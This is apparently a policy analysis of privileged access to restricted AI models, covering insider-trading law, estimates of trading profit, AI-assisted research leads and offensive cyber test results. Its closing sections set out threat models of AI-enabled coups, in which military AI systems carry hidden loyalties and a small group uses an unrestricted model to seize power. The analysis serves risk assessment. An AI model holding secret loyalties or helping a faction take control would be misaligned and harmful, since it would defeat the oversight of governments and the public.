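**An engineer shorts a software company.** The engineer borrows shares in a company whose product the coming model can replace, sells them, and plans to buy them back for less. This is close to *Panuwat*. The engineer owes no duty to the company's shareholders, so the SEC would have to rely on the engineer's duty to the employer. The case would be harder if the employer's trading policy mentioned only its own shares, though an employee's general duty might still be enough.

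Materiality is less certain here than with the developer's own shares, because investors also have to see the connection. Say the model has an 80 percent chance of shipping this quarter, and investors then have a 50 percent chance of recognizing the threat. If the shares would fall 30 percent once they did, the expected fall is 0.8 × 0.5 × 30, or 12 percent. For a diversified company whose shares would fall only 1 percent, the expected fall is 0.4 percent. A model that automates bookkeeping obviously threatens a few accounting-software firms, while one that is slightly better at everything is weak evidence about any one company. In Europe the engineer would probably be liable if the information was specific enough to predict an effect on that company's shares.

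**A developer trades on its own model's analysis of public data.** This is generally lawful in the United States, even if no outsider has a comparable model, because the developer has no duty to the people it trades with and has not taken the analysis from anyone. Similarly, in Texas Gulf Sulphur, the Second Circuit treated the company's purchase of land around the drill hole, while hiding the find from the owners, as a legitimate corporate purpose, although the employees broke the law by trading shares.

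But the data must really be public. A model that has read customers' confidential files may draw on them without anyone noticing, and Michael and colleagues warn about AI agents that put material from several deals into a shared store of knowledge. European law also protects research based on public data, but an unpublished forecast may itself be inside information if the market routinely expects the firm's published forecasts and reacts to them. This exception could matter for a famous developer.

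The two systems may differ more sharply if the developer shorts a software company just before launching a model that will hurt it. In the United States, the secret belongs to the developer, and the Supreme Court in *Chiarella* approved earlier rulings that let a bidder buy a target's shares before announcing its bid. The European regulation allows a firm to act on its own decision to trade, but that exception does not clearly cover knowledge of its own product plans.

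**A partner with preview access does the same.** This case depends on whether the partner is trading on the model's analysis or on what the partner knows about the model. If the partner shorts a translation company because the restricted model's output, based on the company's published accounts, showed that it was running out of cash, the partner is trading on analysis of public data. But if the partner shorts the company after watching the model translate better than the company's own product, it is using confidential information about an unreleased model.

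In the United States, trading on confidential information is illegal only if it breaches a duty, so the developer's contract with its partner matters. If the developer has agreed to the trading, the partner has not deceived it. If the partner promised secrecy but said nothing about trading, the law is less clear. In 2009 a federal court in Texas dismissed a case against the investor Mark Cuban, reasoning that a promise to keep information secret is not a promise not to trade on it. An appeals court revived the case without settling that point, and a jury later cleared Cuban.

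A contract might also limit the model's use to security testing. A trading desk that uses it anyway breaks the contract, but it has misused a tool and not necessarily taken a secret. Prosecutors would have a better case if the partner had gained access by lying about its plans. The contract matters less in Europe, where a partner that knows price-sensitive facts about the model could be presumed to have used them when it trades.

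The same reasoning applies to the bank that finds a flaw in a supplier's software. If the supplier had shared its confidential code with the bank, trading on the flaw would betray the supplier, but US law would normally treat a flaw found in a program on general sale as the product of research. In 2016, for example, the investment firm Muddy Waters openly bet against the medical-device maker St. Jude Medical after the security company MedSec reported flaws in St. Jude's products.

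**An official trades after a confidential briefing.** A government official learns that an export ban on a model is coming and sells the developer's shares. Both US and European law prohibit this. US officials owe a duty to the government, and a 2012 statute expressly bars members of Congress and their staff from trading on nonpublic information (Bullard, 2016, *Insider Trading in a Mannean Marketplace*). The European ban covers anyone who learns inside information through their duties. If the official instead tips a hedge fund, US prosecutors have fewer options. In *United States v. Blaszczak* (2022), the federal appeals court in New York held that a health agency's unpublished plans were not property under the wire fraud statute, so *Carpenter* would be of little help.

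| Case | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer bets on a release date | Probably unlawful. Unsettled: how far the law reaches bets placed abroad | Probably outside the Market Abuse Regulation. Unsettled: how to classify the bet |
| Engineer shorts a software company | Unlawful under the *Panuwat* verdict. Unsettled: the appeal | Probably unlawful. Unsettled: how specific the information must be |
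| Developer trades on its model's analysis of public data | Lawful | Lawful. Unsettled: forecasts that the market expects the developer to publish |
| Partner with preview access does the same | Lawful if the contract allows it. Unsettled: use that the contract forbids | Lawful for analysis alone. Unsettled: how to separate it from knowledge of the model |
| Official trades after a confidential briefing | Unlawful | Unlawful |

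### Four reasons for the law, applied to AI access

A trade may be lawful even if it shouldn't be. The reasons people give for banning insider trading support different conclusions about restricted models.

The most intuitive rationale for insider-trading law is fairness. Corgill describes the usual view that the insider gains unfairly and other investors lose unfairly, because they would have traded differently had they known. A seller who loses to a partner using a restricted model could make the same complaint. But even in *Texas Gulf Sulphur*, the high point of equal access, the Second Circuit required insiders to share only basic facts, not their expert analysis. It counted a rival's greater "evaluative capacity" among the ordinary risks of investing. A restricted model greatly increases its user's evaluative capacity, so under this version of fairness an engineer may not trade on knowledge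 of the release date, but a developer may trade on the model's better analysis.

If inside information is property, using it without permission is something like theft from its owner. This explains why the engineer may not use the employer's secret, but it also implies that the employer may share the secret with anyone. Macey (2023) discusses a contractual view under which a company could let insiders tip outsiders in return for a service, such as a promise to keep buying and selling its shares. An AI developer could likewise give a partner early access in return for testing. The property theory therefore protects developers from employees who misuse their secrets, but it gives the public no protection against how developers themselves use or share them.

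A third concern is that investors will leave a market they think is rigged, or demand a better price for staying. Suppose a dealer trades one share with each of 100 customers and loses $1 to each of the five who know more than the dealer does. The dealer must recover $5 from the other 95, or about 5 cents each. If ten customers know more, the cost to each of the others rises to about 11 cents. Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg (2021), in *Informed Trading and Its Regulation*, argue that this cost arises whether the advantage comes from inside facts or clever analysis, and that both kinds of informed trading also make prices more accurate. On their account, even lawful trading with a restricted model could make markets more expensive to use, but banning it would make prices somewhat less accurate. Which effect matters more depends on how much of this trading there is, and nobody outside the firms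 involved seems to know.

In *Insiders, Outsiders, and Informational Advantages Under the Federal Securities Laws* (1979), Harvard law professor Victor Brudney proposed the test that fits AI access best. It would forbid trading on an advantage that outsiders cannot lawfully overcome by their own effort, however diligent or rich they are. *Internalizing Outsider Trading* explains that when an analyst finds a fact through research, others can erode the analyst's advantage by doing the same work. An insider's advantage is "unerodable," and trading on it makes other investors less willing to put money into the market.

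Brudney was writing about information, so applying the test to a capability requires some care. Outsiders can erode the advantage without using the same model if they can reach the same answer in time to use it. If a public model with an extra $50,000 of computing power would have reached the same conclusion, the restricted model saved its user money but gave no unerodable advantage. Someone applying the test should therefore ask whether outsiders could catch up before the opportunity passes. A rival may match the restricted model in four months, which is soon enough for an investment that pays off over five years but too late for a trade that pays off in ten days.

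### Superior skill and exclusive access

A serious objection to the comparison with insider trading is that investors are supposed to profit from knowing more than others. Even Chief Justice Burger, who would have upheld Chiarella's conviction, wrote that the freedom to keep quiet rewards hard work, careful analysis and astute forecasting. The Mercatus Center's *Laws Against 'Insider' Trading Come With a Great Cost* quotes a later federal court as saying that "nothing in the law requires a symmetry of information." A developer that spends billions of dollars on a model and uses it to study company accounts has done its own research. Taking away the profit might reduce such research and make prices less accurate. Henry Manne defended insider trading itself on related grounds.

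Justice Blackmun's dissent in *Chiarella* distinguished parity of information, under which everyone would have to know the same things, from parity of access, under which everyone could lawfully find them out. Under parity of access, people can still gain an advantage through diligence or talent. But if a developer gives a restricted model to only one of two banks with equally good analysts and equally large budgets, the other cannot catch up by working harder, because its disadvantage comes from the developer's choice of partner.

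This reply is much stronger against the partner than against the developer, which did build the model. It also has to account for other exclusive advantages that the law tolerates. Yadav (2017), in *Insider Information and the Limits of Insider Trading*, describes high-speed traders as "structural insiders" because their position lets them see and act on new data before anyone else can. Their head start troubles Yadav, but the law has not treated them as insider traders. The law also lets a fund own satellites or buy an exclusive dataset. A restricted model differs from these advantages because no outsider can buy it at any price and because it can help with almost any kind of investment.

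Those reasons support changing the law but are unlikely to win a case under current law. The majority in *Chiarella* rejected Blackmun's standard and refused to impose a general duty on everyone in the market without explicit evidence that Congress wanted one. Anyone who thinks a partner's exclusive use of a restricted model is unfair, even when the partner has betrayed no one, will need a new rule.

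## Estimating the profit from privileged access

Whether a new rule is worth having depends partly on how much money privileged access brings in. A developer can profit by selling a model's services, using the model in its own business, or trading other companies' shares based on how it knows the model will affect their prices. Trading profit is easy to overlook because it doesn't come from customers.

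Eli Whitney patented the cotton gin in 1794, then spent years and a great deal of money pursuing people who copied it, with little success. Hirshleifer (1971) pointed out that Whitney could have made a fortune another way. The gin was going to change the prices of cotton, cotton land and enslaved people, and the prospects of shippers, warehouses and the wool trade. Whitney knew this before anyone else, so he could have bought land before announcing the machine.

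Hirshleifer separates an invention's technological effects, which let society make more from the same resources, from its pecuniary effects, which are price changes that enrich some owners at the expense of others. An inventor can profit from both, and the size of one doesn't determine the size of the other. For example, a small improvement in locomotives might lead a railroad to choose a different route, raising land values in one valley and lowering them in the next.

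An AI developer can make more by trading ahead of a model's launch than the model saves its users in a year. Suppose a new model saves bookkeepers $5 million a year, and its launch moves $2 billion of share value from one software company to a rival. If the developer had shorted $100 million of the first company's shares before they fell 20 percent, it would make $20 million, or four years' worth of the savings.

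Private knowledge can be profitable even when it leads to waste. In Hirshleifer's model, a person who secretly knows which of two futures will happen keeps investing for the one that won't, because they can sell the results in advance at prices that don't yet reflect the news. Similarly, an AI developer that knew its model would empty call centers might still finish building a call center if it could sell the building before the news got out.

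Once traders have taken a position, they have a reason to publicize what they know, because they need the price to move. Hirshleifer counts this as a benefit, since other people can then make better decisions. At an AI company, the same incentive could be a hazard. An employee who has shorted a software company's shares has a personal reason to want an early launch, even if the safety team objects.

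Whitney might have had too little money to speculate on a large scale, and many things besides his invention could have moved the price of cotton. Hirshleifer therefore left open whether speculation could replace patents as a reward for inventors. But any trading profit that a developer expects is part of the return it weighs when deciding whether to build. In the earlier example, an expected trading profit of $0.3 billion would raise the developer's rent from $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion.

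### What one informed trader can earn

Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985) introduced the standard model of an insider's profit. In it, one trader knows exactly what a share is worth. *Noise traders* buy and sell the share for reasons unrelated to its value, such as paying for a house. Dealers see only the total of all orders, and competition forces them to set a price at which they break even on average.

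The model needs two quantities. The first, s, is the standard deviation of the share's true value around its starting price, or roughly the size of a typical surprise. The second, u, is the standard deviation of the noise traders' net order, in shares. Both follow a normal distribution. Write g for the gap between the true value and the starting price. The derivation, which Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 3*, sets out for students at Stanford, then takes five steps:

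1. Dealers raise the price by λ dollars for each share of net buying. Noise orders average zero, so a trader who buys x shares expects to push the price up by λx and to make x(g − λx).
2. This profit is greatest when x = g/(2λ). The price then rises by half the gap, the trader keeps the other half on every share, and the expected profit is g²/(4λ).
3. Dealers know that the trader buys β = 1/(2λ) shares per dollar of gap. Their best estimate of how much value lies behind each share ordered is λ = βs²/(β²s² + u²).
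4. Substituting for β gives λ = s/(2u).
5. The average of g² is s², so the expected profit is s²/(4λ), which equals **s·u/2**.

If s = $2 and u = 100,000 shares, dealers raise the price by one cent for every 1,000 shares. When the share is worth $2 more than its price, the trader buys 100,000 shares, pushes the price up by $1 and makes $1 on each, or $100,000 in total. The average profit over surprises of all sizes is also $100,000.

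The noise traders lose that $100,000. Dealers break even, so the noise traders as a group must lose exactly what the insider gains, though some of them make money on a given day. Their orders also hide the insider's, so the insider earns more in a busier market, and the profit doubles if u doubles.

Applying the formula to a product launch requires an estimate of s. In the earlier example, a release that would lift a developer's shares by $20 had a 30 percent chance of happening, so the standard deviation s is $20 × √(0.3 × 0.7), or about $9.17. With the same noise trading, someone who knew whether the release would happen could expect a profit of about $458,000. This is an approximation, because the model assumes that share values follow a bell curve, while a release either happens or doesn't.

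Publishing information normally reduces the insider's profit because it reduces s. If a detailed system card cut s from $2 to $1, the insider would make $50,000. But Smith describes a 1994 model by McNichols and Trueman in which traders have to close their positions quickly. These traders earn more when an announcement is likely, because they profit only once the price reflects the news. An employee betting on next week's launch faces the same constraint.

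### Narrow and wide access

Several people usually share privileged access, and competition between them reduces their combined profit. If N traders all know the true value, their combined expected profit is s·u·√N/(N + 1) and each makes s·u/(√N(N + 1)), according to *Noise and Competition in Strategic Oligopoly* (Dridi and Germain, 2000). A single trader holds back to avoid moving the price, but holding back is less useful when rivals' orders will move the price anyway.

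With s = $2 and u = 100,000 shares, the formula gives these results:

| Informed traders | Profit of each | Combined profit | Part of the gap closed by trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $100,000 | 50% |
| 2 | $47,100 | $94,300 | 67% |
| 10 | $5,750 | $57,500 | 91% |
| 100 | $198 | $19,800 | 99% |

Access is worth far more to each holder when few traders have it. Going from one holder to ten cuts each holder's profit by 94 percent, but ordinary investors' losses fall by less than half. A sole holder would lose $52,900 if a second trader gained access, while the newcomer would gain only $47,100, so the holder has more reason to pay for exclusivity than the newcomer has to pay for entry.

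Widening access reduces traders' combined profit less if their information differs. Dridi and Germain also analyze traders whose information contains independent errors. By their formula, if the variance of each error is 3.5 times the variance of the share's value, ten traders make about $74,500 together, compared with $57,500 if all ten know the exact value. They compete less because they disagree about what to buy. Ten funds that ask the same restricted model the same question would probably get similar answers and compete away much of the profit. If each fund runs the model on its own private data, the funds may keep more of it.

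### From one secret to a stream of analysis

A release date is a single fact about a few companies, but a restricted model can analyze hundreds of companies every week. Suppose it finds small surprises in 300 companies each week, with s = $0.20 and u = 100,000 shares for each. A trader who knew each surprise exactly would make $10,000 per company. If the model's error is as large as the surprise, the profit falls by a factor of √2 under Dridi and Germain's formula, to about $7,100. The total is $2.1 million a week, or $55 million over a 26-week lag. If ten firms had the same output, they would together make about $32 million over the same period.

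These inputs are invented, and s is the hardest to estimate. It should include only what remains unknown after everyone else has used public models, because prices already reflect their analysis. If restricted models are a few weeks ahead of public ones, s could be close to zero for many companies but large for the few questions that only the newest model can answer.

The model also leaves out several things that would change the answer. Its insider has unlimited money, doesn't mind risk and can't be prosecuted. The model covers only one round of trading. Kyle shows that with continuous trading, the insider buys gradually and, by the end, the price reflects everything they know. The noise traders keep trading however much they lose, whereas real investors might leave, which would reduce both u and the insider's profit. The number of informed traders is also fixed, so the formula can't show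 whether an insider discourages other people from doing research.

### Whether insider profits reward innovation

Henry Manne argued in *Insider Trading and the Stock Market* (1966) that companies should be free to let insiders trade. He thought salaries reward innovation poorly because nobody can say in advance what a new idea will be worth, whereas trading gives innovators a reward that grows with the value the market places on their idea. He also argued that insider trading moves prices toward their true values, which helps investors direct money to where it is most useful. On this view, an AI researcher who makes a breakthrough should be able to buy shares before the company announces it.

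The reward from insider trading depends on how far the price moves and how much money the trader has, not on who did the work. An accountant who hears about a breakthrough over lunch can make the same trade as the researcher behind it, and with more savings can profit more from it. Insiders can also profit from failure by shorting the shares. A partner with preview access has an even weaker claim to this reward, since it may have contributed nothing to the model.

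In his claim about prices, Manne assumes that insiders add their knowledge to everyone else's. Fishman and Hagerty (1992), in *Insider Trading and the Efficiency of Stock Prices*, showed that insiders may discourage some of the research that others would do.

In Fishman and Hagerty's model, outside analysts pay for imperfect information about a company, and an insider gets better information free. Suppose research costs each analyst $6,500 and has an error as large as the typical surprise. With s and u as before, ten analysts do the research and make about $6,900 each before costs. An eleventh would reduce that to $6,100, so nobody else joins. If an insider who knows the exact value also trades, only six analysts can still cover their costs. The insider adds as much to the price's accuracy as three analysts would, but four have left, so the price becomes slightly less accurate. Ordinary investors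 also lose more, about $76,400 instead of $68,800.

Fishman and Hagerty expect insiders to harm price accuracy most in large companies, which many analysts follow. In a small company with one analyst, the insider may drive that analyst out and still make the price more accurate. The harm is also smaller if analysts' costs vary, because fewer of them quit. Their analysis suggests that a fund with exclusive access to a restricted model could make prices more accurate for companies that few analysts follow and less accurate for heavily researched ones.

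Fishman and Hagerty also doubt that companies would restrict insider trading enough on their own, because accurate share prices help people outside the company and shareholders have no reason to take that benefit into account. They also find that, for a given amount of information and number of traders, prices are most accurate when everyone's information is equally good. This is an argument for equal access that doesn't rely on fairness.

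### Evidence from hacked earnings reports

Insiders seldom reveal what they knew and when, but one hacking scheme provided unusually good data. Between 2010 and 2015, hackers broke into Marketwired, PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute corporate news. Clients uploaded their earnings reports hours before publication, and the hackers sold the reports to people who traded on them before the news came out. *Price Revelation from Insider Trading* (Akey, Grégoire and Martineau, 2019) reports that the ring made more than $100 million.

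Each company typically used one newswire, and the hackers had access to different newswires at different times, so Akey and colleagues could compare exposed announcements with unexposed ones. When an announcement was exposed, about 15 percent of the earnings surprise reached the share price before publication. The effect was strongest for large surprises. It appeared only in companies with high institutional ownership, whose shares tend to be easy to trade, and in those with forecasts from at least five analysts.

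This is well below the half that Kyle's model predicts for a single informed trader. But the government refused to release the full list of trades, so Akey and colleagues had to treat every announcement on a hacked newswire as exposed, including any that the traders ignored. They regard their estimate as a lower bound. In the final version of the study, they also found that dealers widened the difference between their buying and selling prices, so some of the cost fell on other investors.

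The study supports Manne on one point, that illegal trading made prices more accurate. But companies were going to publish the same news within hours, and few investment decisions could have improved in the meantime, so society gained very little for the $100 million. Trading on advance knowledge of a model's launch date seems to offer similarly little benefit, but early news of a flaw that a company hopes to hide for years could be much more useful.

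US authorities charged more than 20 people. Those in Ukraine were not extradited, and the others pleaded guilty or were convicted.

### Known cases at AI companies

In February 2026, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential company information to bet on prediction markets. OpenAI disclosed neither the employee's name nor the bets, so the profit is unknown. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, the financial data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 Polymarket wallets since March 2023, many of them tied to the release dates of OpenAI products.

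In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new wallets bet a total of $309,486 on the correct outcome. That total is the amount staked, not the profit. In November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, another new wallet bet that he would return. It made more than $16,000 and never placed another bet. These patterns are suspicious but don't prove that insiders placed the bets, since an outsider acting on a rumor might also open a new wallet.

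The largest alleged profit, about $1.2 million, is in the case against the Google employee, an engineer named Michele Spagnuolo. In May 2026, US prosecutors charged Spagnuolo with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering for allegedly using unpublished data to bet on who would top Google's list of the most-searched people of 2025. The winner was the singer D4vd, whose odds on Polymarket had been close to zero, according to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026). At such odds, a small stake can return a large profit. If a contract that pays $1 costs one cent, $10,000 buys contracts that could pay $1 million, provided that enough people will take the other side.

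Google said the data came from a tool available to all its employees (Grantham-Philips, *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges*, 2026). The case therefore involved information shared widely within the company, not privileged access to a model. Spagnuolo's lawyers moved to dismiss the charges in September (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026). Prosecutors have also charged a US soldier with making more than $400,000 by betting on the fall of Venezuela's president, using classified knowledge of the raid that removed him. The soldier pleaded not guilty.

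All these cases concern facts about companies or governments. None of these reports documents anyone profiting from trades based on a restricted model's analysis. The lack of documented examples is weak evidence that such trading doesn't happen, because it is often lawful and a firm that had found a profitable method would have good reason to keep it secret.

### Being right about AI and still losing money

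Situational Awareness, a hedge fund run by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, trades on forecasts of AI progress. It lost 65 percent after fees in the third quarter of 2026, according to an investor letter described in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026). In July, its bets on AI stocks, made partly with borrowed money, lost so much that the fund nearly collapsed and sold most of its public portfolio to the investment firm Citadel.

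Even so, the fund was up 88.5 percent for the year through September. If both figures are calculated the same way, $100 invested in January grew to about $539 by the end of June and fell to $188.50 by the end of September. The fund has since stopped borrowing and suspended short selling.

The fund's losses in Dina's account illustrate a risk that also applies to people with a restricted model, although a forecast of AI progress is not inside information and nothing in the account suggests that the fund had such a model. Kyle's insider knows what the share is worth and can wait for the price to reach that value. A real trader who borrows $2 for every $1 of their own loses 75 percent of their money when the shares fall by 25 percent, and the lender may force them to sell before their prediction comes true. A restricted model may predict very well how the next model will affect an industry,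 but investors' reactions also depend on interest rates, wars and how much other funds have borrowed. The formula s·u/2 can therefore greatly overstate the profit of a holder who trades with borrowed money.

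## Judging whether a lead will grow into lasting power

Inside information loses its value to a trader once it becomes public, but someone with access to a restricted model can use it to build a better one and so renew their advantage.

Profit is therefore a poor measure of lasting power. A bank might earn millions from a restricted model but lose its edge once the public gets an equal one, while a developer that earns nothing from the same model might use it to get so far ahead that nobody catches up.

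### How a lead grows

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a leading developer starts three *ordinary months* ahead of its rival. An ordinary month is the progress either developer would make in a month at its old speed. The leader has just finished a private model that doubles its research speed, so it now makes two ordinary months of progress every month.

| Calendar month | Leader's progress | Rival without the model | Lead | Rival with the model from month 3 | Lead |
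|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 15 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| 12 | 27 | 12 | 15 | 21 | 6 |

If the rival never gets the model, the lead after a year is 15 ordinary months. If the rival gets it after three months and also doubles its speed, the lead settles at six. In general, a lead that starts at L and grows for h months of exclusive use, while the leader works s times as fast, reaches

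L + (s − 1)h

If capability doubles every six ordinary months, the leader's models are twice as capable as the rival's with a lead of six ordinary months, and about 5.7 times as capable with a lead of 15.

A rival working at double speed makes six ordinary months of progress in three calendar months. Its three-month lag therefore grows no longer, but now represents a larger gap in progress.

The figure of 15 assumes that after the first three months, something holds the rival back for the rest of the year, such as a secret method or a shortage of computing power. At three months, the rival reaches the point where the leader was when it finished its private model. If ordinary progress was enough to build that model, the rival can then build its own, and the lead stops at six.

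The lead can also keep growing if each new model speeds up research more than the last, even if the rival stays exactly three months behind on the same path. Once the leader has worked at four times the ordinary speed for three months, it is ahead by 12 months of ordinary-speed research. At eight times the speed, it is ahead by 24. Whether this lead becomes lasting power depends on whether the leader can do something in three months that others can't later undo.

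Several other assumptions in the illustration favor the leader. One is that the private model doubles the pace of research as a whole, which takes much more than doubling each researcher's output. If it raised the pace by only 20 percent, a year of exclusive use would extend the lead from 3 ordinary months to 5.4. Another is that rivals don't imitate the leader. A rival that learned enough from the leader's products to work 1.5 times as fast would end the year 9 ordinary months behind instead of 15. Research may also get harder as it advances, which would slow the leader first.

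### Faster AI research

Stix and colleagues work through a similar example. They start from an estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year, meaning that after a year a developer needs only a third of the computing power to train a model to the same performance. They then suppose that an AI system that helps with the research raises this to ninefold a year. At that rate, a threefold improvement takes six months instead of a year, because 9^0.5 = 3.

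Raising algorithmic improvement from 3-fold to 9-fold a year doubles the rate of progress, because 9-fold is two ordinary years' improvement (3 × 3). They describe this as a tripling, but that would mean 27-fold improvement a year, with an ordinary year's improvement taking four months.

METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has nearly doubled, mostly because of AI assistance, so a doubling is no longer far-fetched. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude." They argue that the public should care about internal use even if every model on sale is safe, because a company's internal choices determine which models it will sell later, and when.

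Computing power is the main limit on this route. If a developer has enough for ten experiments a day, a thousand automated researchers can't run more than ten, though they may choose better ones. Stix and colleagues think software improvements alone might sustain very rapid progress. If so, outsiders would lose a useful warning sign, because the developer would not have to buy unusual amounts of hardware. Its staff would also have less time to test each model before putting the next one to work.

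### Entering customers' industries

A developer can also use its model to compete with the businesses that would have bought it. Suppose 40 accounting firms would each pay $1 million a year for a restricted model, or $40 million in total. If the developer could make $100 million a year by running its own accounting business, it would earn more by keeping the model to itself. Once another developer sells an equal model, the other accounting firms can match the first developer's prices, and its extra profit shrinks. But it may keep the clients, data and long contracts it won in the meantime, so a temporary lead can become a lasting position.

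Stix and colleagues expect that companies staffed mostly by AI could outcompete businesses that rely on people in almost any sector. A company can copy AI workers and run them day and night. Regulators may be too slow to respond, and unions have little leverage over a company with few employees.

Stix and colleagues support this prediction with economic reasoning instead of actual cases. They cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $40 million to train but only a few cents per query to run. Such costs help explain why a few companies might dominate the sale of AI, but they are much weaker evidence that the same companies would take over an industry such as accounting. A developer would need a license to run a bank and buildings to run a hospital, and clients want someone they can sue. A developer that enters one customer's industry also gives its customers in every other industry a reason to find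 another supplier.

A less expensive strategy is for the developer to help one company beat its rivals. If it gives its restricted model to only one of two competing insurers, it can share in that insurer's gains without selling policies itself. The favored insurer may then depend on the developer for its advantage.

### Offensive cyber ability

Someone who can break into well-defended computers could steal a rival's research, disable an opponent's systems at a chosen moment, or install hidden access. The most valuable tools for this are *zero-days*, software flaws unknown to the people who would fix them.

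OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability as "Critical" if, without human help, the model can either find zero-days of every severity and build working attacks on them in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. In one of OpenAI's tests, built around 20 serious vulnerabilities, the model found and used two zero-days that were not part of the test, according to Fortune (2026).

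The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested the model on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. In an earlier AISI test in April, the best model had only just managed to take over a small, weakly defended network.

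The network had no active defenders, whereas a real company's security team might have noticed the intrusion and stopped it. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results overstate what an ordinary customer can do. The results are more relevant to restricted models, since people with privileged access may use versions without those safeguards.

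Other tests suggest that models still cannot break into the best-protected systems. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested models against real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 percent of the easy challenges and 39 percent of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14 and 17 percent, respectively. Neither model solved any challenges in the "Elite" category.

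An advantage in finding flaws also wears off as other people find and fix them. Suppose an attacker knows of 100 zero-days and defenders independently fix 10 percent of the remaining ones each month. Fewer than half still work after seven months, and about 28 do after a year. Defenders now work much faster than they used to. The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month this autumn (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But fixing a flaw doesn't remove an intruder who has already used it, so a short lead could give an attacker access that lasts for years.

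Weaker attackers are benefiting from AI too. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre attributes much of the recent increase in these attacks to attack software combined with cheap, capable open models. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, so the increase is evidence that basic hacking ability has spread, but not that criminals have tools as capable as the best restricted models.

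Defenders may need privileged access themselves. Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that OpenAI gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol, after many had complained that models refused their requests. Such access can reduce an attacker's lead, but it helps the vetted organizations before everyone else.

### Political and military use

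The most serious concern is that a small group could use a restricted model to take control of a government. Stix and colleagues describe two ways this could happen.

In the first case, a company gains power without anyone planning it. A government comes to rely on the company's models for intelligence, cyber operations and strategic advice. The company then influences decisions that voters expect elected officials to make, and officials can't easily overrule advice they can't check independently.

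In the second, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's newest model. They may begin with legitimate work and gradually start using the model for their own ends. It helps them find people's weaknesses, persuade them and plan complicated operations. Corporate wrongdoing usually requires many employees, any of whom might refuse or keep a record, but this group needs far fewer.

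Stix and colleagues list several ways such a group might then seize power, drawn from *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), which gives the fuller argument. The group could give military AI systems hidden loyalties or exploit their willingness to follow illegal orders. It could also hack automated weapons, secretly develop new ones, or paralyze the response before opponents can organize.

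Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have needed many people's cooperation, and that soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can refuse orders. Advanced AI could weaken this protection in three ways. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Developers could build secret loyalties into systems that other people then rely on. And a few people could have exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, which they could use to gain power until a coup became possible.

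The argument about exclusive access depends on how good everyone else's models are. If a legislature, the courts and several companies had models as good as the plotters', they could use them to look for the plot, check suspicious claims and protect their own systems. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend sharing the most advanced systems with several groups, and they advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. On this view, a gap in access inside a company can be as dangerous as one between companies, because if only five people can use the best model, the company's other employees are as poorly placed to resist them as the public is.

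The scenarios in both reports require more than a capable model. Hacking automated weapons gives a group control of an army only if the army relies on such weapons, and armed forces usually take years to adopt new equipment. A three-month lead would probably be too short for a group with no existing power to take over a state. It might be long enough for someone who already commands troops or runs a ministry, so a head of government with privileged access may be more dangerous than a company with the same model. Hidden loyalties are a particular concern because they could remain in military systems long after the developer had lost its lead.

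### Dependence on access

People who could criticize a developer may also want early access to its models. Early access lets a reviewer publish on launch day, a consulting firm advertise its experience with the new model, and an official give an agency better tools. If the developer chooses who gets the next model early, all of them have a reason to soften their criticism, even if nobody threatens them.

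Suppose early access is worth $50,000 to a reviewer, who expects a 90 percent chance of being invited back after a friendly review and a 60 percent chance after a harsh one. A harsh review therefore costs the reviewer an expected $15,000 (0.3 × $50,000). A large newspaper can ignore that loss more easily than someone who makes a living from videos about AI. Stock analysts have a similar problem when they depend on company managers for information.

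When fewer people have access to a model, each of them has more influence on public opinion. In June 2026, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners approved by the US government (Constantin, 2026). Until the wider release, few people outside those organizations could check what OpenAI or its partners said about the model. Firms that hoped for early access next time also had reason to stay on good terms with both OpenAI and the government.

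Early praise doesn't prove bias, because a developer may invite people who already like its products, or the model may be good. One could compare early reviews with reviews of the same model by people who had to wait, and check whether critics lose their access. If early reviewers are more favorable only to the developers that invite them, dependence on access becomes a more likely explanation.

Some evaluators remain critical of developers that give them access. METR, for example, criticized Anthropic despite having free use of its models. But even an honest evaluator can depend on the developer for what it may see and publish, as METR did when Anthropic redacted its evidence.

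Companies and governments can come to depend on each other. Stix and colleagues suggest that a company might tell a government about its internal models in return for energy and better security. This could improve oversight, but an official who needs the partnership to succeed may be reluctant to report that it is failing.

### Why a lead might not last

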